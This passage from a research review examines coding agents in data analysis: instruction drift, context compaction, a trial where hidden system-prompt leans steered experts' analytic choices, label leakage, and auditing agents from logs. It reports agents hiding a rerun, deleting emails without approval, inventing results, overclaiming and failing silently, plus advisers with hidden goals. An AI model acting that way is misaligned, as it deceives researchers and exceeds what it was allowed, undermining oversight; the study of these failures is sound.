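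The written results matched the execution logs in nearly all runs, although the agent based its summary of the crashed analysis on a corrected rerun that it did not disclose. Of the 17 narrative summaries, 8 were satisfactory, 7 had minor problems and 2 had serious ones. In one serious case, the agent claimed one drug was superior when the reference analysis had found no difference. In the other, an error in splitting the intervals produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949 and reversed an effect. The agent then reported that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time.

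Some of these failures seem to come from incomplete instructions, because the agent did much better once told what to do. Stating the boundaries largely fixed the samples. None of the original runs tested the Cox model's assumptions, but 17 of 18 runs included diagnostic checks when Wu and colleagues later asked for them. Better wording alone might not have prevented the injection count failure, where the agent had an explicit instruction with a reason, or the script that contradicted the agent's own plan.

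The reference analysis also had two weaknesses, and the agents reproduced both. Some of its variables violated the model's assumptions, and it did not cluster by patient, which matters when the data include both of a patient's eyes. Matching the reference shows only that an agent did what the original researchers did. A researcher who expected clustering would still have had to ask for it.

This was a small study of one model on one cleaned dataset. The model could also recall some of the published results but does not seem to have copied them. When asked separately, it gave the published figure of 5,978 eyes, but in its analysis it reported 5,794, the count from its own code.

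### Long analysis sessions

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether an agent follows a researcher's methodological preferences throughout a long data analysis. In the closest experiment, *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned public data-analysis notebooks into 68 sessions averaging 33 requests each. Later requests depended on filters, definitions and results from an average of 11 turns earlier. In one 36-turn analysis of Netflix data, a request changes the cutoff for what counts as a long film, but only for that question, and a later request returns to scores from 12 turns before.

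The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of the requests correctly. Across models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Agents often used the wrong version of the analysis or built on an earlier wrong result, and long-session problems like these made up 52% to 69% of all errors. Simple failures to recall something were relatively uncommon.

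The decline probably overstates how quickly an agent loses an instruction, because errors carry forward and Xu and colleagues deliberately removed some reminders of earlier definitions. The sessions also test whether the agent knows which definition currently applies, whereas a preference such as "never trim" should apply throughout. In *IDA-Bench*, an earlier test by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), a simulated user also guides an analysis over several rounds. But its scores depend on the final numerical output, so an agent could use a different method from the one requested and still do well.

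A researcher may also change her mind during a session. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revised or withdrew requests. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversations increased. Giving the models a correct statement of the user's final wishes helped, but they still did worse than when they received the task in a single message.

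### What happens when the conversation is shortened

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches this limit, most agent software has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. The agent can usually reopen its data and scripts afterwards, but it loses any instruction that the researcher gave only in conversation unless the summary includes it.

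Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. In a wider test with instructions added to long conversations, an average of 17% were kept after compaction. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions from real software projects.

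These figures come mainly from small open models, and the best system tested, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A researcher's preference about method is an instruction about how to work, so summaries may be especially likely to drop it.

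### When the instruction is still there

Many researchers and programmers put lasting instructions in a project file, such as CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how often Claude Code followed an instruction in such a file to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. The study checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. In the main experiment, compliance ranged from 45% to 84% depending on the task, even though the instruction was trivial. The length of the file, the position of the instruction and a contradictory instruction elsewhere had no detectable effect on compliance.

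Compliance did tend to fall within a session. Each additional function had about 5.6% lower odds of including the comment. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% would be at about 69% ten functions later:

0.80 / 0.20 = 4, and 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25, which corresponds to 69%.

The decline was not steady, however, and one of the three longer tasks showed none overall. McMillan also noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs replication. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,541 sets of changes made by agents in real projects against instructions from the project files. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. A preference in the second group would be lost from the start, even in a short session.

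An agent can also break an instruction it can repeat. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs with firm constraints, then repeatedly asked for improvements such as more novelty or an extra component. Nearly all the models could restate the constraints accurately when asked, but an AI judge found that 8% to 93% of their proposals, depending on the model, stretched or broke at least one. This is probably the closest test of constraints on research design, though the models wrote proposals and analysed no data.

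Most of these cases were mild, and a second AI judge was much stricter. Human raters, who looked for outright violations, found them in 7.7% of proposals written in one step and 36.6% of those written under pressure to improve. Asking an agent to repeat its instructions is therefore a poor way to check that it is following them. The decline may eventually stop. In other multi-turn tasks, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that departures from the user's instructions levelled off and that reminders reduced them.

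Compliance is also hard to measure when an agent would have done the same thing without the instruction. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on programming sessions and identified which rules went against the models' usual behaviour, partly by running tasks with the rules removed. The models followed 72% to 86% of all rules. Every model did worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. An AI judge made most of these assessments, but the gap was larger, 13 points, for rules that a program could check.

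In the same results, rules that required an action or set a minimum were broken 23.8% of the time, and rules that prohibited something or set a maximum were broken 20.8% of the time. This gives little support to Wu and colleagues' suggestion that models have particular trouble with instructions to leave something out.

Telling an agent not to trim outliers is a weak test of whether it follows instructions. None of the 620 finance runs treated outliers, so an agent that leaves them alone may just be following its default. A better experiment would ask for a specific outlier treatment near the start of a long analysis, run the same sessions without that request for comparison, and check the code for every model the agent fits afterward.

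## How an agent's preferences become the researcher's own

Checking an agent's code against the researcher's instructions only works for choices she gave instructions about. For most choices, she approves the agent's proposal instead. For example, the agent might suggest controlling for occupation in a wage analysis. If she reads its reasons and agrees, the analysis seems to follow her preferences. But she may have had no view about occupation until the agent offered one, and she might have agreed just as readily if it had suggested leaving occupation out.

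A researcher's approval of an agent's proposal is good evidence of what she wants only if she would not have approved a different one. A single session can't show whether that is true, because nobody can repeat it with the same person and an agent that argues for the other option. A trial that randomly assigns which option each person's agent argues for can show it for a group.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code use found a similar division in programming, where people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. In a data analysis, though, most of the decision points concern how to do the analysis.

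### A trial in which coin flips set the agent's advice

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), adds that 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience, and that all had passed a causal inference test.

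The participants acted as analysts for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. Each participant received data on the farms and had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

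They faced five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists from the study's diagram:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | crop yield per hectare | yield relative to operating cost |
| Comparison | difference-in-differences | adjusted levels |
| Farms covered | enrolled farms | the full membership |
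| Weighting | every farm equally | farms by their production |
| Recommendation | roll out | discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares the change at enrolled farms with the change at farms that did not enroll. The alternative compares the farms' productivity levels after adjusting for measured differences between them. According to 新智元, each of the four analytical choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

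For every participant and every decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, called its lean. The agent received its leans in a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the prompt required the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone, and abandon its lean if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

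### How far the lean decided the analysis

Across four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, regardless of what the participant would have chosen alone, so the figure would be about 50% if the agent had no influence.

Herdağdelen and colleagues express the effect as a difference of 72 percentage points. This is the share of participants who chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. With leans split evenly, the two figures are linked:

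effect = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

If nobody picks an option just to contradict the agent, the 72 points mean that in 72% of decisions, the participant would have made the opposite choice had the coin landed the other way. In the other 28%, the participant would have chosen the same option regardless, and the agent favoured that option about half the time. An approval in this trial therefore revealed little about the participant's own preference, because when a participant agreed with the agent, the chance that the agreement depended on the coin was 0.72 / 0.86, or about 84%.

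The small sample does not put this result in doubt. A rough 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from 81% to 91% if all 200 decisions were independent, and from 76% to 96% if each participant's four decisions carried no more information than one.

Before analysing the results, the researchers had registered four effects to estimate:

| Effect of the agent's lean on | Estimate | p-value |
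|---|---|---|
| The option chosen, across the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Switching sides after taking one | 53 points | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The second row concerns people who already had a view. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% changed sides, which implies about 7% did so when it agreed. This is harder to explain as people filling a gap in their thinking. But this result probably rests on few cases. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of decisions, which leaves about 46 decisions in which a participant could have spoken first, and the agent would have opposed only about half of those.

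A lean towards "roll out" may have had a moderate effect on the recommendation or almost none. A p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 35 points if the test was two-sided, and a wider one if it was one-sided.

The agent may still have influenced participants' recommendations through the earlier decisions. The leans on those four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The earlier choices probably moved the estimate above or below the board's threshold, and participants then followed their estimates. This analysis was exploratory, and some of the accuracy may be luck, because four leans can combine in 16 ways and there were at most 50 recommendations. Still, a researcher who wants to keep the agent from swaying the conclusion may need to guard the choice of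 outcome measure more than the conclusion itself.

### What participants said afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in at least one answer. Participants who had always chosen the option the agent leaned toward were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

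These figures are less damning than they look. Analysts who choose difference-in-differences usually defend it by saying that it removes fixed differences between farms. That is the standard reason, so the agent would have given it too. Showing that the agent supplied the argument requires knowing how often people who chose the same option without an agent give the same reason. The near-verbatim answers are better evidence. Analysts who don't mention the agent aren't necessarily concealing its role, since people asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it, not an account of how they came to choose it.

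The 52% also concerns the recommendation, which the agent directly influenced least. A participant who weighed the estimate against the threshold had some reason to call the recommendation her own, and would be mistaken mainly about how much of the estimate was hers.

Either way, readers could not have told from these justifications which choices the agent had determined. Asking experts whether something influenced them is unreliable in other fields too. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents, with seven to nine years' experience on average, valued homes after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

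Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence on the analysts, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. With 50 people, the trial could have detected only a large difference between groups.

### What the agent's help was worth

In the same report, 55% of the analyses people did without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Working without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes instead of 65.

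This group had only 11 people, so the percentages mean about 6 flawed analyses out of 11, compared with 3 out of 50. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p ≈ 0.0005 by Fisher's exact test). But 新智元 reports that these 11 chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the coin flips that guard the main result against such differences don't apply to this comparison.

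Even a much smaller benefit would matter to a researcher deciding whether to use an agent, because a serious flaw can make an estimate worthless, whereas following the agent's preference in this trial led from one defensible analysis to another. The trial therefore gives no reason to prefer working alone. But it suggests that an agent influences a researcher's open choices while also helping to reduce errors, so a drop in errors does not show that the researcher has kept control of those choices.

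### How far the trial's results carry over

The researchers told the agent to take sides. According to KIberblick, it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An agent without such instructions might explain the case for both options more often, and might then have less influence.

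The agent would still have preferences without assigned leans. When the researchers ran it that way, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Nobody has measured how persuasive these default preferences are. A trial could compare agents that have assigned leans with one that has none. Because the default preferences would not be randomly assigned, the trial would need another way to learn what each participant would have chosen alone, such as asking them beforehand.

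The participants did a single task with synthetic data, and they knew the methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist might already have had firm views on yield per hectare and defended them. The cooperative was also invented, so participants had less reason to argue than an analyst who must face a real board. Nearly a third of them had two years or less of professional experience in analysis.

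The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from fitting a plan to results they have seen, so registering late gives weaker protection. The 72-point effect would survive most reasonable analyses, but the late registration is another reason for caution about the figures of 17 and 23 points. The trial also came from Anthropic, which makes the agent. Its main finding is unflattering to the product, but its figures on errors and time are favorable.

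### When delegation hides an error

Every assigned option in the farm task was defensible, but Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched people use an agent on a task where its usual approach was wrong. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, to think aloud as they worked. Participants had 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

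The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. In the researchers' own trials, an agent given only the task description invented a rule that used variables such as working patterns to label employees as leavers, then predicted those labels from the same variables. The model scored above 90% accuracy because it was recovering the agent's rule. Statisticians call this label leakage, and the score does not show whether the model can predict who will actually leave.

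Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this error in their models, and none of the 11 noticed it. Four of them counted as experts based on their self-rated data-science skills. Only two people in the study showed that they had recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Participants who kept more of it tended to finish less of the task (rank correlation −0.59) but understand their analysis better (0.73). The researchers measured understanding by asking, for example, which variables the model used and how the substitute label was built. One designer sent two prompts, completed every required part and could answer none of these questions. Another spent the session asking the agent about concepts and built almost nothing.

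The study concludes that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants with high understanding scored 62% on validity and those with low understanding scored 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The leakage appeared in four of six experts' models and seven of nine novices' models. Participants who never built a model could not make this error, which further complicates the comparison. There is better evidence that a finished notebook was a poor guide to whether its owner understood it.

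Confidence was not a reliable guide either. Participants who reported more trust in AI before the session were more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were neither more complete nor more valid. Novices also overestimated their own involvement, rating it before the session about one point higher on a five-point scale than the researchers then observed, while experts were close to accurate on average. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because participants rated their usual work and then faced an unfamiliar task, but only four of the 20 changed their rating after the session.

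One expert data scientist described how an agent's first attempt can shape what a person later wants: "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." He fully understood his analysis but finished only an eighth of the task.

Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses because they studied 20 people from one company under a short time limit. Their results seem to conflict with the farm trial, where the agent's users made fewer serious errors, but that trial used a stronger model, allowed more time and recruited people trained in the relevant methods. Also, nobody in the attrition task attempted the main assignment without AI, so it is unknown how many would have made the same mistake by hand.

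### Is it a failure to follow a defensible suggestion?

A researcher who accepts an agent's analysis despite label leakage has clearly made a mistake. Research on overreliance covers mistakes like this, in which a person accepts wrong advice or rejects correct advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this framework requires a correct answer, which did not exist for the decisions their participants made.

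The agent in the farm trial deceived nobody, but its users' approval would have been nearly useless for finding out if it had. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. In financial decisions, 87% of participants called such an adviser helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral one. A rating of "helpful" is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with a neutral adviser as with a manipulative one. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise their probability that the adviser was neutral from 50% to only about 53% after hearing that the user found it helpful.

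The analysts arguably did nothing wrong. Many probably had no opinion when the agent advised them, and it gave them true and relevant reasons. Researchers often take methodological advice from colleagues and statisticians, and a preference formed by listening to a good argument is still a preference. The trial did not compare the agent with a human adviser, so it can't show that a confident colleague would have had less influence. It also didn't distinguish participants who were convinced from those who just went along.

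The coin flip weakens this defence. If participants had weighed the arguments for both options, changing which one the agent argued for would have changed few choices. It changed most of them, so whether participants were convinced seems to have depended largely on which case they heard. That would be harmless for someone indifferent between two options with the same consequences, but here the options could change the advice to the board.

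How much it matters that a researcher defers to the agent also depends on the choice. Choosing between difference-in-differences and adjusted levels is a judgement about which assumption is more plausible, and an agent that knows the methods and has examined the data may judge it well. Choosing between yield per hectare and yield relative to cost is a decision about what the cooperative values. So is the choice of weights, since weighting farms equally describes the typical member and weighting them by production describes the cooperative's total output. Statistical skill can't settle which of these the board meant. A researcher who defers on such choices lets the agent choose the question, when she could have asked the board or reported both answers.

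Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on the nonprofit AI institute's interviews with 17 scientists, points out that a researcher who delegates a task is still responsible for how it is done. Before putting his name on an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. By that standard, a researcher can accept the agent's suggestion if she can also make the case for the option she turned down. Most of the trial's participants may never have heard that case, which is why Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents argue for both options or ask for the user's view first.

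### Many researchers, one adviser

The coin flips gave different participants different leans, so the agent's influence largely cancelled out across the group. In ordinary use it would not cancel out, because everyone using the same model gets the same defaults. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers warned of a false consensus.

Suppose a share *p* of researchers would choose an option on their own, a share *s* consult a model that favours it, and a share *f* of those who consult it follow whatever it favours. The share who end up choosing the option is then

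*p* + *s* × *f* × (1 − *p*).

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed had doubled since March 2026, to 40% in October. Take *s* = 0.4 and the trial's *f* = 0.72. An option that 30% of researchers would have chosen alone would reach

0.3 + 0.4 × 0.72 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50,

and if everyone used the model, it would reach 80%. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because researchers use several models and an uninstructed default may persuade fewer people than an assigned lean. But it shows that a shared default could spread even if a researcher reviews and approves every single analysis. Each approval would look like an independent judgement in favour of the option, though many would trace back to the same advice.

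This also makes departures from convention harder to detect. The finance and immigration studies could compare agents with human teams because those teams had chosen their methods before coding agents existed. If every team in a new many-analyst study worked with agents, the study might find that agents and humans agree closely only because the humans had taken the agents' advice. Later studies will need some teams that work without agents or that record their choices before consulting one.

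## Auditing a finished analysis from its report, code and logs

In the farm trial, the reasons analysts gave for their choices did not show which choices the agent had determined. The agent's files are a better source. They usually include a written report, the code that produced the numbers, and a log of the commands the agent ran and the outputs it read. An auditor, human or AI, can detect more with each of these, but many auditors see only a summary.

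### Reviewing a summary

Miao and colleagues tested what reviewers can detect from a summary, using the final analyses of their 160 agents with assigned beliefs. For each analysis, a reviewer received the research question, a description of the dataset, and a list of the main choices: outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and method of inference. Readers of a typical publication get about this much information. The reviewer then judged whether the analysis contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate.

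An AI reviewer, Codex running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the rate barely changed when it repeated the review. Its pass rates for agents with opposed beliefs did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. Other agents had already criticised and revised the reports, which may have removed some errors.

Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They did not know that an agent had done the work. In 31 of the 40 cases (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

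The human reviewers mostly disagreed about which analyses were flawed. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, averaged 0.30. AC1 is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and it copes better than the more common Cohen's kappa when most items get the same rating. For pass-or-fail ratings,

AC1 = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), with *C* = 2π(1 − π),

where *P* is the share of cases in which two raters agree and π is the average pass rate. The average reviewer passed 69% of the analyses, so *C* is about 0.43, and an AC1 of 0.30 implies that two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time. But two reviewers who each passed 69% at random would agree

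0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 57%

of the time. Three such reviewers would give a majority pass to

0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 77%

of analyses, almost exactly the observed figure. The calculation is rough, because 0.30 is an average over pairs of reviewers, but it suggests that the 78% is weak evidence that the analyses were sound. The reviewers may have had different standards, or the summaries may have left out what they needed.

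The AI reviewer was not a good substitute for the human majority either. It agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, while a reviewer that passed every analysis would have agreed on 31.

A summary is useful to someone who can compare it with many others. Miao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, from descriptions of the immigration specifications, whether each estimate was positive or negative. Given one specification of each kind, the model would rank the positive one higher about 92% of the time. The choices therefore predict the direction of the result well, but a reviewer who sees one summary at a time can't learn this.

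### Judging an analysis by its results

A reader who can't check the method may rely on the results instead. For a predictive model, the report usually includes a score for how well it predicts. Leakage can inflate that score by giving the model information it would not have in real use.

*LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build clinical prediction models and found that those with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its leakage audit. In records of 430,731 hospital admissions, the agents used late laboratory measurements, procedures and length of stay, none of which a doctor knows when a patient arrives. The leakage added 0.38 to the area under the precision–recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare. It added only 0.07 to another common score, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, so how suspicious the result looks depends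 on which score the agent reports.

A standard procedure that repeatedly adds the variable that most improves the model also chose the invalid variables, so the problem is not specific to language models. Anyone who has several agents build models and picks the one with the best score risks the same mistake.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) compared the performance agents claimed for their models with the models' actual scores. Agents estimated performance by holding out some time periods for testing. Neighbouring periods are nearly identical, so an agent that held out periods at random tested its model on data much like its training data. Agents did this in 28 runs, and in 26 of them they claimed a score more than 0.2 above the actual one. When the prompt told agents to leave a gap between training and test periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. Some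 agents based on Anthropic's Opus and Fable models noticed the problem without being told.

An auditor who looks only for implausibly good results can miss leakage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same analyses for five kinds of leakage. The size of the effect on scores depended on the kind of leakage and the kind of model, and for some ways of preparing the data the effect could be small or go in either direction.

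Wrong answers to other kinds of question can also look normal. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-science agent called DS-STAR scored zero on tasks with known answers. In 405 of them (70%), the agent returned a normal-looking result without reporting any failure. Real research has no answer key, and rerunning the code only confirms that it runs. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that code that calculates a measure correctly on the wrong part of the data will pass its software tests and still give an invalid result.

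### Reading the full transcript

Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI auditor detected known flaws in AI-run research projects far better with the logs and code than with the paper alone, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026).

Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate outputs. They introduced the audit because some agents in pilot runs had reported entirely invented results, and others had recalled published findings about referees instead of analysing the data. An auditor can catch both by checking whether the numbers in the report appear in the outputs.

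The auditor scored each run on questions such as whether it had estimated the required quantity, whether the standard errors suited the design, and whether the evidence justified the verdict. It passed 67% of runs overall, and the table shows the percentage it rejected under each prompt.

| Model | Hypothesis implausible | Neutral | Hypothesis plausible | Search for support | Forceful search for support |
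|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Asking agents for support more than doubled the rejection rate, while stating a belief hardly changed it. According to the auditor's comments, agents that were asked for support searched through specifications and overclaimed much more often. A reviewer who saw only a summary could hardly have detected the searching.

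If the transcripts included the prompts, though, some of the increase may have come from the auditor reading the request. The forceful prompt told the agent in capital letters to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis. An auditor of ordinary research may not see the researcher's request, and might then reject fewer of these runs.

The 67% and the 86% come from different experiments. *ForkSCOPE* mistakenly gives 86% as the pass rate of Bertran and colleagues' auditor. The prompts account for much of the gap, since that auditor passed 77% to 79% of the runs whose prompts did not ask for support. The rest could come from the extra information in the transcripts, but the tasks, agents and review questions also differed.

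Even with the rejected runs removed, the conclusions disagreed. In the television data, estimates from the approved runs ranged from negative to positive. The agents had used different controls, regression methods, standard errors and ways of combining the survey years. The auditor was meant to reject invalid analyses, so making one of these choices instead of another was not grounds for rejecting a run.

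### When the log is incomplete or hard to use

An audit depends on agents keeping proper records, which they often don't. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents research problems based on 15 papers and required supporting files, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and a record of attempted work. In 128 of the 135 submissions, these files were missing or inadequate. A researcher should therefore have the software save the log automatically rather than rely on the agent to write one.

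The way a log is organised also affects how accurately it can be audited. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves checkpoints and records where each result came from. AI auditors checking research claims for errors were more accurate with this system's records than with those from either the research agent Kosmos or an ordinary coding agent.

An auditor who reads the log may also reach a different judgement from one who reads the report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analyses, including some that the agent should have stopped because the next step was not justified. Agents handled 17% of these cases correctly when judged by what they executed, but experts who read the reports accepted 50%. In matched cases where the agent should have continued, 90% were correct by execution and 75% according to the experts.

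Such differences can arise when an agent runs an invalid calculation and then leaves it out of the report. If the conclusion doesn't depend on that calculation, the report may be fine. But the agent may have chosen its next steps after seeing the result, and only the log would show that.

### Mapping decisions from code and prose

Most of these audits give one judgement for a whole run. *ForkSCOPE*, by Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, instead extracts the individual decisions from a large collection of analyses. The researcher first sets the scope in an interview, and the system then works in four main steps, each of which uses language models.

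The system first divides the written report into claims and the code into groups of lines. Every line of code must belong either to a decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing plots. If any lines are left over, the software rejects the division and prompts the model to try again.

Next, the system links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. It marks a decision as silent if no claim matches it, and as mismatched if a claim describes it differently from the code. In the wage analysis, the decision to delete the top 1% of wages would be silent if the report never mentioned outliers, and mismatched if the report contained a claim that every worker was kept.

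The third step merges different descriptions of the same action into one option. For example, one agent may write "winsorise at 1%" and another "cap wages at the 1st and 99th percentiles". The system merges two descriptions if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did. If this is uncertain, it keeps them apart, because a wrong merge would record agreement where there is none.

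Finally, the software puts two options in the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. Deleting extreme wages and keeping them belong to the same fork, while taking the logarithm of wages and clustering by town belong to different forks because an analyst can do both. Robustness checks are an exception. An analyst may fit the main model with all workers and then refit it without outliers, but these options are still rivals. The software also checks the scripts and separates options it had grouped as rivals if they appear together in at least two analyses.

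### What the written reports left out

Balaji and colleagues applied the system to the red-card question. They used 204 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from Bertran and colleagues' experiment, covering all five prompts, and the scripts of 19 human teams from the original study. The system extracted 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 777 options and 317 forks.

About 64% of the decisions in the agents' code could be recovered from their reports, compared with 53% for the human teams. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for humans. The agents' reports therefore seemed to describe their analyses at least as completely and accurately as the human teams' reports did, but 19 teams are too few for a firm comparison.

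Only 7% to 9% of decisions were silent, yet the reports reveal at most about two-thirds of the decisions, probably because many reports mention a decision too vaguely for a reader to reconstruct it. For example, "we adjusted for player characteristics" can be linked to code that controls for position and height, so the decision isn't silent. But someone who read only that sentence wouldn't know which characteristics the analyst had used.

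The silent decisions are still notable because most of the prompts told the agents to document all their methodological choices. But the rate of silent decisions is uncertain. It roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used Sonnet instead of Opus to link the code and prose, and they have not established which model was more accurate.

### Which forks mattered

Most of the 317 forks appeared in only a few analyses. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options for each fork,

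1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

where each *s* is the share of analyses that take an option. Two equally popular options give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.2. They called a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and its effective number was above 1.5. Seventeen forks qualified.

This definition is easier to meet than it sounds because the formula counts "never reached this fork" as an option. If half the analyses reach a fork and all of them make the same choice there, the effective number is 2 and the fork counts as pivotal. Any fork that between 25% and about 79% of analyses reach qualifies, even if all of those analyses make the same choice. Only one of the 18 forks that met the first condition failed the second, so some of the 17 may be choices that many analysts never faced rather than choices they disagreed about. A researcher looking for contested methods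 should recalculate the shares among only the analyses that reached each fork.

Balaji and colleagues also estimated how much each fork contributed to the agents' verdicts, using a wider set of 36 forks. The method for calculating standard errors contributed most, nearly three times as much as the next fork. In runs not used to fit the model, the forks together predicted 29% of the variation in verdicts but only 8% of the variation in estimated effect size. The difference makes sense if the agents' choices mostly changed how certain the result looked, as clustering does in the wage example.

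The ranking does not show that standard errors caused the verdicts. Agents prompted to support the hypothesis were also told to prefer methods of calculating uncertainty that favoured it. They may have reached more supportive verdicts for other reasons, such as searching harder.

### Fixed lists and lists built from the code

The alternative is to list the forks in advance and have a model classify each run's choices, as Huang and colleagues did in the finance study. Agents' and humans' choices then have the same labels, so a researcher can easily compare the share of agents taking each option with the share of humans. She can also include every fork she cares about before she sees any results.

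But a fixed list misses anything it does not include, such as the third of choices that did not fit Bertran and colleagues' list. *ForkSCOPE* found at least 91% of the decisions on that list, but about 60% of the decisions it encountered most often were not on it. One was searching through specifications outside the code that the agent finally delivered. Another was turning off all software warnings, which someone designing a list of statistical choices would be unlikely to think of.

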